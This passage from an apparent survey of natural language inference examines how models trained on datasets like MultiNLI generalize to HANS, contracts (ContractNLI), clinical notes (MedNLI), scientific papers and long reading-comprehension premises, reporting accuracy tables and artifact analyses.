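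The test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 30,000 pairs. For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being implausible. For templates that depend on how a particular verb behaves, they used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set. HANS has only two labels, so neutral and contradiction both count as non-entailment.

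McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN combines words according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The fourth model was BERT-base. The table gives percent accuracy, with the HANS results split by whether the heuristic gives the right answer.

| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap, right | Subsequence, right | Constituent, right | Overlap, wrong | Subsequence, wrong | Constituent, wrong |
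|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models predicted entailment for almost every pair. Random guessing among three labels would have done far better on the pairs where the heuristics fail, with an accuracy of about 67%. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) points out that such guessing favors non-entailment on HANS, because two of the three labels count as non-entailment.

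BERT's few successes were uneven. It correctly labeled half of the pairs in which the hypothesis is a clause that the premise introduces with a word such as "if" or "unless," but none of the pairs in which the hypothesis only swaps the premise's subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators."

People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI, but their mistakes differ from the models' mistakes. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76% on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The Turk workers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so they were not following the heuristics.

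BERT learns to tell subjects from objects during pre-training. Other researchers had found that it can match verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the failure came largely from the training data, because training on MultiNLI does little to make a model use the syntax it has learned. As evidence, they showed that adding 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MultiNLI, which enlarged the training set by about 8%, raised BERT's accuracy to 100% in all six columns.

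BERT might have memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment several times, each time withholding a few templates from training. BERT was right on every subject-object swap even when it had trained on none. But when they withheld the passive sentences that entail their hypotheses, BERT got all of those wrong. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the remaining passives, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

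### One hundred training runs

BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed when it learned to pass HANS, going from 84.1% to 84.4%. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found that even models trained on the same data can have similar accuracy on MultiNLI but different accuracy on HANS. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI 100 times from the same pre-trained weights, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier.

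On MultiNLI's matched development set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. On the HANS pairs where the overlap heuristic fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. For subject-object swaps alone, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

The in-domain score cannot separate these models because MultiNLI contains so few pairs on which they would differ. Let $q$ be the share of in-domain pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer. Suppose two models perform equally well on all other pairs and have accuracies $b_1$ and $b_2$ on these. Their overall accuracies then differ by

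$$\text{Acc}_1 - \text{Acc}_2 = q\,(b_1 - b_2)$$

The 261 pairs that contradict the heuristic make up less than 0.07% of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs. If such pairs are equally rare in the development set of 9,815, a 50-point difference in accuracy on them changes the overall score by about 0.03 points, or roughly three pairs. The 100 scores span 1.2 points, or about 118 pairs, so ordinary variation hides the difference. Because these pairs are so rare, abandoning the heuristic also does little to improve a model's fit to the training data. McCoy and colleagues think that many solutions fit MultiNLI about equally well, and that small accidents determine which one a training run reaches.

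*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) supports this view with an experiment that blended the weights of two of the same models in gradually changing proportions and tested each blend. The blends tended to work well at every proportion when both models relied on overlap, but tended to do badly at intermediate proportions when only one did, as would happen if the two kinds of model were separate solutions.

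Dutt and colleagues trained each of their models three times on SNLI and found little variation between runs. BERT-base's scores on HANS had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. The difference from the 100-run experiment is smaller than it looks, because Dutt and colleagues reported accuracy on HANS as a whole. In the 100 runs, nearly all the variation was in one of six equal-sized categories, which had a standard deviation of 12 points, or about 2 points when averaged over all of HANS.

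### Replacing the final classifier

A model that fails HANS may still encode the information needed to pass. Its encoder, which comes from the pre-trained model, turns the premise and hypothesis into a list of numbers, and a small classifier turns that list into a label. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) tested these parts separately. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, froze the encoders, and trained a new linear classifier on labelled examples from each outside dataset. If the new classifier does well on held-out examples, a flat boundary can separate the labels in the encoder's output. As a control, they repeated the procedure with shuffled labels.

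The original BERT classifier averages 97.7% accuracy on HANS examples where the heuristics are right and 32.4% where they are wrong.

| Test set | Original classifier | New linear classifier | Control with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 65.0 | 95.6 | 56.2 |
| Numerical reasoning | 42.6 | 97.4 | 51.5 |
| SICK | 56.4 | 87.4 | 60.0 |

Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that poor accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. The encoder may distinguish the labels while the classifier, trained only on MultiNLI, has its boundaries in the wrong place. This fits well with the SICK result, where changing only the last step made BERT about as accurate as the BERT that Kalouli and colleagues fine-tuned on SICK from the start (85.3%). We would expect this if much of the loss on SICK came from a different labelling rule.

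The HANS result is harder to interpret because all HANS pairs come from 30 templates, each with only one label. A new classifier could score highly by recognising the template, even if the encoder's output did not represent entailment. Shuffling the labels does not rule this out, because it also breaks the link between template and label. A stricter test would train the new classifier on some templates and test it on others, as McCoy and colleagues did when they retrained the whole model. A new classifier does not always score highly, however. Delbari and Pilehvar also trained BERT to recognise paraphrases and tested it on PAWS, a set of misleading sentence pairs with many words in common, where the new classifier reached only 61.4%, against 57.2% for the control.

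In another experiment, Delbari and Pilehvar removed the overlap cue from the training data by selecting 235,000 MultiNLI pairs in which the three labels were equally common at every level of word overlap. BERT's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 48.8% on the HANS pairs where the heuristics fail, but fell from 97.7% to 79.1% on the others, and its overall score fell slightly, from 65.0% to 63.9%. Delbari and Pilehvar take this as evidence that overlap is not the main cause of the failure. The cue clearly had some effect, because BERT predicted entailment less often without it. But BERT got no better at telling valid inferences from invalid ones, so removing a shortcut does not ensure that a model learns the correct rule.

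They also attribute the variation between training runs to the final classifier. Two BERT models scored 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS, yet a new classifier could separate the output of either model's encoder with about 95% accuracy. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared McCoy, Min and Linzen's successful and unsuccessful models and instead found differences inside the encoder, mostly in its later layers. Both findings can be true, since two encoders may arrange the same pairs differently and still keep the labels separable.

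The model's errors look the same to a user wherever in the model they originate, but the repair depends on their source. If the encoder's output is adequate, training a new final layer on some labelled examples of the new text may be enough, though Delbari and Pilehvar note that finding the right decision boundary requires labels that are often unavailable.

### How much of the loss comes from artifacts?

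HANS contains only pairs that fit its templates, so it cannot show how much artifacts matter in ordinary text. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, trained nine neural models on SNLI and averaged their accuracy over 14 other datasets. They reasoned that datasets from different sources are less likely to share SNLI's artifacts. For comparison, they included a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It used 19 handcrafted measures of how the two sentences compare, such as their difference in length and the similarity of their wording. Some of the results, in percent accuracy, are:

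| Model | SNLI | Mean of 14 datasets | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 32.8 | 47.1 | −14.3 |
| Hypothesis only (fastText) | 66.9 | 45.8 | 21.1 |
| Random forest | 54.0 | 53.2 | 0.8 |
| LSTM | 72.7 | 49.0 | 23.7 |
| InferSent (a BiLSTM) | 83.7 | 52.7 | 31.0 |
| ESIM | 87.5 | 56.0 | 31.5 |
| BERT | 90.6 | 62.2 | 28.4 |

BERT was the only model above 60%. The random forest lost almost no accuracy and scored higher than three of the neural models, including InferSent, which had beaten it by almost 30 points on SNLI. The random forest's accuracy was already low on SNLI, but the comparison still shows how much of a neural model's lead there can disappear on other data.

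The drops in this benchmark have several causes. On five of the 14 datasets, including SICK, BERT did worse than the majority baseline, which has the advantage of being set to each dataset's most common label. One of the five, JOCI, takes its labels from a five-point likelihood scale. Only the highest rating counts as entailment and only the lowest as contradiction, a standard that a model cannot learn from SNLI.

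Some artifacts also carry over to other datasets. The hypothesis-only classifier, trained on SNLI, scored about 44% on MultiNLI, roughly ten points above chance. Workers wrote both datasets under similar instructions, so some shortcuts a model learns from one also work on the other, and the drop in accuracy between them will understate how much the model relies on artifacts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* reports a similar problem in question answering, where some outside test sets share shortcuts with the training data.

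Zhang and colleagues also tested five methods that discourage a model from using hypothesis-only cues. The most successful, DRiFt, first trains a hypothesis-only model and then trains the main model on what the first cannot predict. With DRiFt, a BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 79.6% to 71.3% on SNLI and rose from 49.4% to 52.7% on the other datasets. The gap between the two shrank by 11.6 points, but only 3.3 of those came from better performance on the other datasets, and the remaining 8.3 came from the lower SNLI score. This suggests that hypothesis-only artifacts mainly inflate the in-domain score, and that much of the accuracy lost on new text came from these artifacts rather than from inference. DRiFt does not target other cues, such as word overlap, so the total effect of artifacts could be larger.

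A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to artifacts. If it has never seen the legal meaning of a term, balancing the labels in its training data will not teach it that meaning. HANS isolates failures that do come from artifacts by using common words and short sentences, so neither vocabulary nor length can explain the errors.

The Stress Test, a dataset that adds irrelevant phrases to MultiNLI pairs without changing their labels, helps to separate the effect of cues from the effect of length. Delbari and Pilehvar's BERT scored 84.4% on MultiNLI's mismatched pairs. When the hypothesis ended with a phrase such as "and false is not true," which adds a negation but no information, accuracy fell to 56.0%. With "and true is true" it fell to 59.0%. The strangeness of the phrases is unlikely to be the main reason for these drops, because accuracy was still 82.3% when "and true is true" was repeated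 five times at the end of the premise. BERT could ignore those 20 extra words, so the result may not hold for a contract of several thousand tokens, where a model has to find the relevant clause.

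## Contracts and clinical notes: unfamiliar subject matter

A contract poses at least two problems for a model trained on short everyday texts. The language is legal, and the relevant clause is one of many. Schuster and colleagues separated these problems by using a dataset in which annotators had marked the relevant clauses.

*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) contains 607 non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which a party promises to keep information secret. It pairs every contract with the same 17 one-sentence hypotheses. Annotators labelled each pair as entailment, contradiction or "not mentioned", which corresponds to neutral. For entailment and contradiction pairs, they also marked as evidence the sentences or list items that justify the label. A contract has about 78 sentences and list items on average, and most of these pairs have only one or two marked.

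One hypothesis is "Receiving Party may share some Confidential Information with some of Receiving Party's employees." Koreeda and Manning give the example of a clause that forbids the recipient from disclosing the information to anyone "except its employees or partners". The clause supports the hypothesis, although most of it is a prohibition.

### Reading only the relevant clauses

Schuster and colleagues built SENTLI by fine-tuning the pre-trained language model T5-large on about 1.65 million pairs from SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI, FEVER and VitaminC, none of which contain contracts. In their first test, they gave SENTLI only the marked evidence as its premise, so it did not have to search a long document. They compared it with a T5-large trained on ContractNLI.

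They scored each label by its F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the model's predictions of that label that are right, with recall $R$, the share of pairs with that label that the model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| Training data | Contradiction F1 | Entailment F1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | .616 | .882 | .749 |
| SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI | .616 | .869 | .742 |
| All five general datasets (SENTLI) | .661 | .904 | .782 |
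| ContractNLI | .815 | .971 | .893 |
| All five and ContractNLI | .813 | .978 | .895 |

SENTLI's shortfall is .111, which is an estimate of how much legal language lowers the score when length is not a problem. The shortfall is .154 for contradictions and .067 for entailments. With training on MultiNLI alone, the average shortfall is .144. Adding SNLI and ANLI did not reduce it, but adding the two fact-checking datasets did. For models trained on contracts, the general datasets brought almost no further improvement.

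The estimate of .111 is probably too high, because the 17 hypotheses are the same in training and testing. A model trained on contracts can learn what each hypothesis means to the annotators, who worked from guidelines with examples for each one, while SENTLI has only the wording. One hypothesis is that the agreement "shall not grant Receiving Party any right to Confidential Information". A contract that lets the recipient use the information for a project does, literally, grant a right to it, but Koreeda and Manning's title for this hypothesis is "No licensing", which is narrower.

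Two of Koreeda and Manning's results show how much a model can gain from a fixed set of 17 hypotheses. When they left out the "not mentioned" pairs, a program that ignored the contract and gave each hypothesis its most common label was right 81.4% of the time. In another experiment, on whole contracts and all three labels, they replaced the text of each hypothesis with an arbitrary symbol. The accuracy of a BERT-large model trained on contracts fell only from 87.5% to 84.9%, so the model had learned most of what it needed about the hypotheses without their text.

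Unfamiliar vocabulary does not seem to be the main difficulty for models trained on contracts. Koreeda and Manning tested a BERT-base pre-trained on case law instead of general text, and its accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for the ordinary version. Further pre-training on non-disclosure agreements raised BERT-base to 86.4%, but BERT-large stayed at 87.5%.

Exceptions caused more trouble. Contracts often state a general rule and then reverse it for certain cases, sometimes pages later. Koreeda and Manning looked at pairs whose correct label was the less common one for that hypothesis, so a model could not succeed by giving the usual answer. Their BERT-large model got 77% of these right when the evidence sentence contained no exception, and 40% when it did. When the exception was in a different part of the contract, the model got none right, compared with 72% otherwise. The figures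 for pairs with exceptions come from only a handful of cases, but they fit the idea that the model falls back on the usual answer when a clause has a complicated structure.

### Searching the whole contract

With a whole contract as the premise, SENTLI judges the hypothesis against each sentence separately. This keeps the inputs close in length to its training data. Schuster and colleagues then need an aggregation rule, which turns the sentence scores into one verdict. Their simplest rule, retrieve-and-predict, takes the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score found anywhere in the contract. If $p_{y,i}$ is the score of label $y$ for sentence $i$, the rule computes

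$$\bar{p}_{\text{ent}} = \max_i p_{\text{ent},i}, \qquad \bar{p}_{\text{con}} = \max_i p_{\text{con},i}$$

and predicts the label with the larger value if that value exceeds 0.5. Otherwise it predicts neutral.

In one contract, the passage with the highest contradiction score for the hypothesis "Confidential Information shall only include technical information" was a definition that covers "any information of whatever form". This is the right evidence, and it does contradict the hypothesis. The passage with the highest entailment score was a stray fragment, "You the subject-matter expert," which is unrelated to the hypothesis.

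Such fragments are a risk because a single false alarm can determine the label for the whole contract. Suppose each irrelevant sentence has a 1% chance of scoring above 0.5, independently of the others. If a contract has 80 sentences and never mentions the subject of the hypothesis, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{80}$, or about 55%, so a model that is very accurate on single sentences can still be wrong about most of these contracts.

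Reranking joins the $K$ sentences with the highest entailment scores and the $K$ with the highest contradiction scores into one short premise, then runs the same model again. The model can then compare the competing sentences directly. Schuster and colleagues rerank twice, once with the entailing sentences first and once with the contradicting ones first, and average the results. The table gives F1 scores for whole contracts.

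| Model | Contradiction F1 | Entailment F1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each hypothesis | .083 | .428 | .256 |
| SENTLI, retrieve-and-predict | .257 | .573 | .415 |
| SENTLI, reranking with $K=1$ | .363 | .659 | .511 |
| SENTLI, reranking with $K=5$ | .404 | .652 | .528 |
| T5-large trained on ContractNLI | .512 | .691 | .601 |
| SENTLI with ContractNLI added to its training | .521 | .754 | .637 |

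Reranking closed about half the gap between .415 and .637 without any legal training. Much of SENTLI's shortfall on whole contracts therefore came from an aggregation rule that magnifies occasional errors on irrelevant sentences. Reranking barely helped the version trained on contracts, which reached .639 with $K=1$ and fell to .619 with $K=5$. That model's training data included irrelevant contract sentences labelled neutral, so it may have already learned to disregard them.

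Part of SENTLI's drop from .782 on the evidence to .415 on whole contracts comes from a change in the examples, so the drop does not measure the effect of length alone. The evidence-only test leaves out every "not mentioned" pair, because those pairs have no evidence to show. The whole-contract test includes them, and they are the pairs that a long text makes hardest to judge. Even the program that never reads the contract drops from .442 to .256 between the two tests.

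SENTLI was still fairly good at finding the right clause. It ranked a marked sentence first 61% of the time, compared with less than 1% for random ranking. When Schuster and colleagues set the cut-off low enough to find 80% of the marked sentences, 41% of the sentences SENTLI returned were relevant. The figure was 31% for SentenceT5, which ranks sentences by how similar they are in meaning to the hypothesis. For the hypothesis about technical information, SentenceT5's top result was a clause about using confidential information only for the project, which is on the same topic but does not show whether the hypothesis is true.

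### Clinical notes

MedNLI, a dataset built from medical records, tests models on unfamiliar subject matter with short inputs. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018) describes the dataset, whose premises are sentences from the "Past Medical History" sections of hospital notes. Four clinicians wrote the hypotheses, following instructions modelled on SNLI's. For the premise "Patient has type II diabetes," the instructions gave "Patient suffers from a chronic condition" as an entailment and "Patient has hypertension" as neutral. The clinicians produced 14,049 pairs in six weeks. Premises average 20 tokens and hypotheses about 6, so MedNLI resembles SNLI in length and method but not in subject.

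Romanov and Shivade trained a simple bag-of-words model, InferSent, and ESIM on MedNLI's 11,232 training pairs and compared them with the same models trained on general data.

| Model | Trained on MedNLI | Trained on SNLI | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 70.2 | 48.4 | 21.8 |
| InferSent | 73.5 | 49.3 | 24.2 |
| ESIM | 73.1 | 50.3 | 22.8 |

Models trained on a single MultiNLI genre instead of SNLI had shortfalls of 21.4 to 29.1 points. ESIM's shortfall of 22.8 points is at least five points larger than the one Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found when they trained it on SNLI and tested it on MultiNLI. The true difference may be greater because MedNLI's training set is small.

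Training models on general data before medical data also helped little. They gained at most 2.4 points over models trained on MedNLI alone, and ESIM gained at most 0.3. Prior training on SNLI had helped Bowman and colleagues' network far more on SICK, which describes everyday scenes, as SNLI does.

Word representations learned from clinical notes helped more, raising InferSent's accuracy by 2.3 points, or by 3.1 when they were first trained on Wikipedia. Representations learned from summaries of biomedical articles added only 0.6 points, although that collection was almost three times as large. Clinical notes have their own abbreviations and shorthand, which a model may not learn from published research.

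The remaining errors give some idea of what the models lacked:

- **Normal ranges.** From "WBC 12, Hct 41," a clinician can infer that the white blood cell count is slightly elevated. The models predicted contradiction.
- **Abbreviations.** "No CP or fevers" entails that the patient has no angina, since CP stands for chest pain. The models predicted neutral.
- **Medical findings.** An electrocardiogram with "T-wave depression" is not normal, so a hypothesis that it was normal is a contradiction. The models again predicted neutral.
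- **Clinical phrasing.** "Denied headache" contradicts "Patient has headaches" because clinicians use "denied" to record that a symptom is absent. The models treated the question as open, which would be reasonable if the word had its everyday meaning.

The first three errors involve missing facts, while the last is closer to a difference in labelling rules. Romanov and Shivade used a network of medical terms to direct the models' attention to related concepts, but accuracy rose by at most 0.3 points. Few pairs contained directly linked concepts, which suggests that many of the inferences take several steps.

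A lack of medical knowledge does not explain the whole shortfall, because MedNLI has annotation artifacts too. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) trained fastText on the hypotheses alone, without the patients' notes, and it labelled 62.6% of the test pairs correctly. That was over 12 points better than the SNLI-trained models, which were given both texts, and within 11 points of the best model trained on MedNLI.

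The cues are medical versions of those in SNLI. The premises describe intensive-care patients, so clinicians can easily write a false hypothesis by saying that the patient is well. Phrases such as "normal heart rhythm" and "normal vision" therefore indicate contradiction. When Herlihy and Rudinger selected pairs in which the premise describes a medical problem and the hypothesis denies it or reports a normal finding, 83.8% were contradictions. Neutral hypotheses often supply a likely cause, such as a drug overdose for a patient in a confused state. Some of the 21 to 29 points therefore reflect the clinicians' writing habits, though these experiments cannot show how many.

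### Newer models on medical text

Large language models have overtaken the 2018 models without training specifically for MedNLI. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested 56 of them zero-shot, with instructions but no examples from the dataset. On the English pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 88.0%, GPT-5 scored 86.3%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.4%.

*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, includes a sample of 150 MedNLI pairs. Five commercial models scored between 85.3% and 91.3% on the English versions, with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 at the top. With so few pairs, a difference of two or three points between models could easily be due to chance.

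These scores may be near the limit of what the labels can measure. In a pilot for MedNLI, two radiologists labelled each other's pairs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. Kappa adjusts the rate of agreement $p_o$ for the rate $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If each label is equally common, $p_e$ is one third and a kappa of 0.78 corresponds to agreement on about 85% of pairs. Most disagreements were between entailment and neutral. One radiologist would consider what is generally true, while the other would think of exceptions, such as a patient who was lying. The final dataset has only one clinician's label for each pair, so a model that scores around 90% agrees with the labels at least as often as the two radiologists agreed with each other.

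Extra medical training does not reliably improve accuracy. In *HealMed*, the medical model MedGemma-27B scored 82.0% on the English MedNLI pairs, while the general-purpose Gemma-3-27B scored 88.7%. Strong results on short clinical notes also do not carry over to all medical text. The commercial models did less well on BioNLI, a set of paired biomedical statements, where they scored between 72.7% and 79.3% in English.

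Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) report much worse results in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*. They tested six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four kinds of clinical inference, with ten items of each kind. The models averaged 25% accuracy on these items, but 91.8% on true-or-false statements about the medical knowledge each item required. In one item, a woman with severe kidney disease is taking a high dose of the diabetes drug metformin, and the hypothesis predicts several benefits, including protection for her kidneys. Some answers labelled the hypothesis neutral, even though the models consistently judged it true that the dose was unsafe for her. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but cannot apply it reliably.

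The labels cast doubt on part of this conclusion. One premise reports that 8 of 20 wounds had healed two weeks after treatment with a cream, with no untreated group for comparison. The hypothesis is that the cream speeds up healing. The template for these items labels them all contradictions, but the evidence doesn't show whether the cream works. Jullien and colleagues define contradiction as two statements that cannot both be true, but both of these can be, and they describe a model's answer of "neutral" as correct. A model that reasons well about the missing comparison could therefore score zero on such items. The true-or-false questions are also easier, since guessing scores 50% and the statement already mentions the relevant problem.

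### New subjects with the same labels

Research papers allow a cleaner test, in which the subject changes while the labels and the collection method stay the same. In *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference*, Shaik, Sadat and colleagues (2025) took models trained on sentence pairs from computer science papers and tested them on 2,400 pairs from psychology, engineering and public health. The four labels differ from those of ordinary NLI. Besides entailment and neutral, they include "contrasting", for sentences that a writer might link with "however", and "reasoning", for those linked with "therefore". The collection method removes the linking words, and human annotators confirm the labels in the test set.

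The scores below are macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the four labels, given as percentages. SciBERT is a version of BERT pre-trained on scientific papers. The two training sets are SciNLI, from computational linguistics, and MSciNLI, from five other areas of computing.

| Model and training set | Computer science | New subjects | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SciNLI | 78.2 | 75.4 | 2.8 |
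| RoBERTa, MSciNLI | 77.0 | 75.4 | 1.6 |
| RoBERTa, both | 78.8 | 78.1 | 0.7 |
| SciBERT, SciNLI | 77.1 | 76.3 | 0.8 |
| SciBERT, MSciNLI | 76.7 | 77.7 | −1.0 |
| SciBERT, both | 77.4 | 78.2 | −0.8 |

These drops are much smaller than the losses on MedNLI, and pre-training on scientific text removed most of them. The new subjects have no training set, so nobody can calculate a shortfall. Shared artifacts may also make the drops look smaller. Shaik and colleagues conclude that their data has no hypothesis-only artifacts, because accuracy falls sharply when a model sees only the second sentence. But RoBERTa still scored 54.6 in that test, about twice what guessing among four equally common labels would give. It had learned cues in the second sentence from computer science papers, and they evidently still worked in psychology and public health.

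Unfamiliar labels hurt performance far more than unfamiliar subjects do. GPT-4o, which had no training on this task, scored 50.3 on the new subjects when given only a description of the four labels. Adding one example of each label to its instructions raised its score to 62.7. Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well, so both 2024 models were still some 15 points behind SciBERT, a far smaller model. Four examples can teach a model very little about psychology or engineering, so GPT-4o's gain of 12 points most likely came from the examples clarifying what the labels meant.

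## Long premises: reading-comprehension passages and court opinions

ContractNLI's premises are both long and written in legal language, so results on contracts cannot show how much length alone matters. In *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*, Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020) proposed the "long premise conjecture", that models trained on premises of a sentence or two cannot draw inferences from longer texts. They argued that this is the main reason such models do badly at answering questions and checking summaries.

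Testing the conjecture required NLI data with long premises, which was scarce in 2020. Reading-comprehension tests were plentiful, and each already had a passage, a question and several possible answers.

### Turning questions into hypotheses

Mishra and colleagues used the passage as the premise and merged the question with each answer option to make a hypothesis. The passage entails the hypothesis made from the correct option but not those made from the wrong ones, so the data has two labels instead of three.

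One question is "What building were the four captives inside on Tuesday?" and the answer is "CNN headquarters." A program using grammatical rules combined them into "The four captives inside on Tuesday were CNN headquarters." BART, a language model fine-tuned for this task, wrote the much better "The four captives were inside CNN headquarters on Tuesday." But BART sometimes left out or invented information, so Mishra and colleagues accepted its sentence only if its length was 0.8 to 1.2 times that of the question and answer combined. The question and answer here total 11 words, so BART's nine-word sentence is within the limits of 8.8 and 13.2 words.

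Another question is how suburban commuters travel in Copenhagen, and the answer is that about a third of them go by bike. BART dropped the "third," and its sentence was too short to pass. The rule-based version that replaced it keeps the fraction but is barely grammatical. It begins "Suburban commuters travel to about one third of the suburban commuters."

Despite such sentences, the conversion lost little information overall. RoBERTa scored 84.0% when trained and tested on the converted version of RACE, a large collection of exam questions, and 84.3% on the original. Mishra and colleagues also converted MultiRC, whose questions often require combining several sentences; DREAM, which is based on dialogues; and CosmosQA, whose questions are about things a passage implies but does not state.

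### Evidence for the conjecture

Mishra and colleagues trained a separate RoBERTa model on each dataset and tested it on the others. The published version of the study, *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Question Answering and Text Summarization* (Mishra, Patel and colleagues, 2021), added a model trained on ANLI. The table gives percent accuracy and mean premise lengths in words. Italics mark results for models tested on the dataset they trained on.

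| Training data | RACE (271 words) | MultiRC (252) | DREAM (110) | CosmosQA (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| MultiNLI (22 words) | 44.3 | 60.6 | 67.8 | 38.1 |
| MultiNLI, premise split into sentences | 41.0 | 61.7 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| ANLI (54) | – | 68.0 | 74.1 | 49.7 |
| CosmosQA (75) | 49.3 | 48.8 | 72.5 | *83.9* |
| DREAM (110) | 65.0 | 71.1 | *83.3* | 61.0 |
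| MultiRC (252) | 58.0 | *81.2* | 67.1 | 43.7 |
| RACE (271) | *84.0* | 77.4 | 83.6 | 73.6 |

The RACE model beat the MultiNLI model on every test. Mishra and colleagues pooled the development sets of all four datasets and grouped the examples by premise length. The MultiNLI model's accuracy declined sharply on premises longer than 150 words, while the RACE model's declined much less.

Pooling the datasets makes that decline hard to interpret, because their mix changes with premise length. Judging by the averages, most premises over 150 words come from RACE and MultiRC, and few come from DREAM, where the MultiNLI model does best. RACE also has four options per question, so a random guess is less likely to be right. Some of the decline may therefore be due to different questions rather than longer premises.

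The results on news summaries are better evidence. In FactCC, a model judges whether a summary sentence is correct according to an article, and the articles average 546 words. In a second test, a model ranks alternative summaries of an article and succeeds if it puts a correct one first. A simpler version of the ranking test uses one sentence from the article and one from the summary.

| Training data | FactCC, balanced accuracy | Ranking, single sentences | Ranking, whole summaries |
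|---|---|---|---|
| No inference training | 54.8 | 56.0 | 50.5 |
| MultiNLI, whole article | 51.9 | 81.8 | 49.5 |
| MultiNLI, article split into sentences | 69.9 | 81.2 | 66.4 |
| CosmosQA | 56.0 | 76.4 | 49.5 |
| DREAM | 75.7 | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| MultiRC | 82.0 | 72.2 | 67.2 |
| RACE | 86.6 | 86.6 | 75.7 |

With a whole article as the premise, the MultiNLI model was barely better than guessing on FactCC. Splitting the article into sentences and taking the highest entailment score raised its balanced accuracy by 18 points, so the model could often identify the evidence when given one sentence at a time. The ranking results show a similar drop, from 81.8% on single sentences to 49.5% on whole summaries. The premise does not account for all of the 32-point gap, because the whole-summary test also has longer hypotheses.

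Among the four converted datasets, those with longer premises produced models with higher FactCC scores. The amount of training data does not explain this ranking. DREAM is the smallest of the four, with 6,116 questions, but the model trained on it scored nearly 20 points higher than the model trained on CosmosQA, which has almost four times as many questions.

### The shortest passages, the lowest score

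The reading-comprehension results fit the conjecture less well. Guessing scores 33.3% on both CosmosQA and DREAM. CosmosQA has the shortest passages, but the MultiNLI model scored 38.1% on it, compared with 67.8% on DREAM, where premises are about 50% longer. The home models did about equally well on the two datasets, scoring 83.9% on CosmosQA and 83.3% on DREAM. The MultiNLI model therefore fell short by 45.8 points on CosmosQA and 15.5 on DREAM, whereas a simple effect of length would have produced the larger shortfall on DREAM.

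One likely reason is that CosmosQA's questions require readers to infer what the passage doesn't state, so the correct answer is often the most plausible explanation of what happened. MultiNLI's annotators learned to label statements that might be true as neutral. A model that has learned this rule may give low entailment scores to both the right answer and the wrong ones, which leaves little basis for choosing between them. This difference in labelling rules would arise even with short passages.

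The form of the training task also seems to matter. RACE, DREAM and CosmosQA all require a model to choose the best of several hypotheses about one passage. In MultiRC, more than one answer can be right, so a model must judge each hypothesis separately, as in MultiNLI. The MultiRC model was trained on premises more than ten times as long as MultiNLI's, but it did about as well as the MultiNLI model on DREAM (67.1% against 67.8%) and only somewhat better on CosmosQA (43.7% against 38.1%). The CosmosQA model was trained on much shorter passages than the MultiRC model but scored five points higher on DREAM.

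Unfamiliar vocabulary is not a good explanation for the loss of accuracy. Mishra and colleagues found that MultiNLI's training data contains 84% of the distinct words in CosmosQA, and RACE's contains 85%. The models' scores also hardly changed on examples whose words nearly all appeared in the training data.

They also considered whether the automatic conversion gave the RACE model an unfair advantage, since the model had trained on hypotheses with the same awkward phrasing as the test. When they rewrote some hypotheses by hand, the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 72% on 50 CosmosQA questions, from 50% to 54% on 50 DREAM questions, and from 52% to 55% on 100 MultiRC examples. Because the model did better on the rewritten hypotheses, they concluded that the conversion had not given it an unfair advantage.

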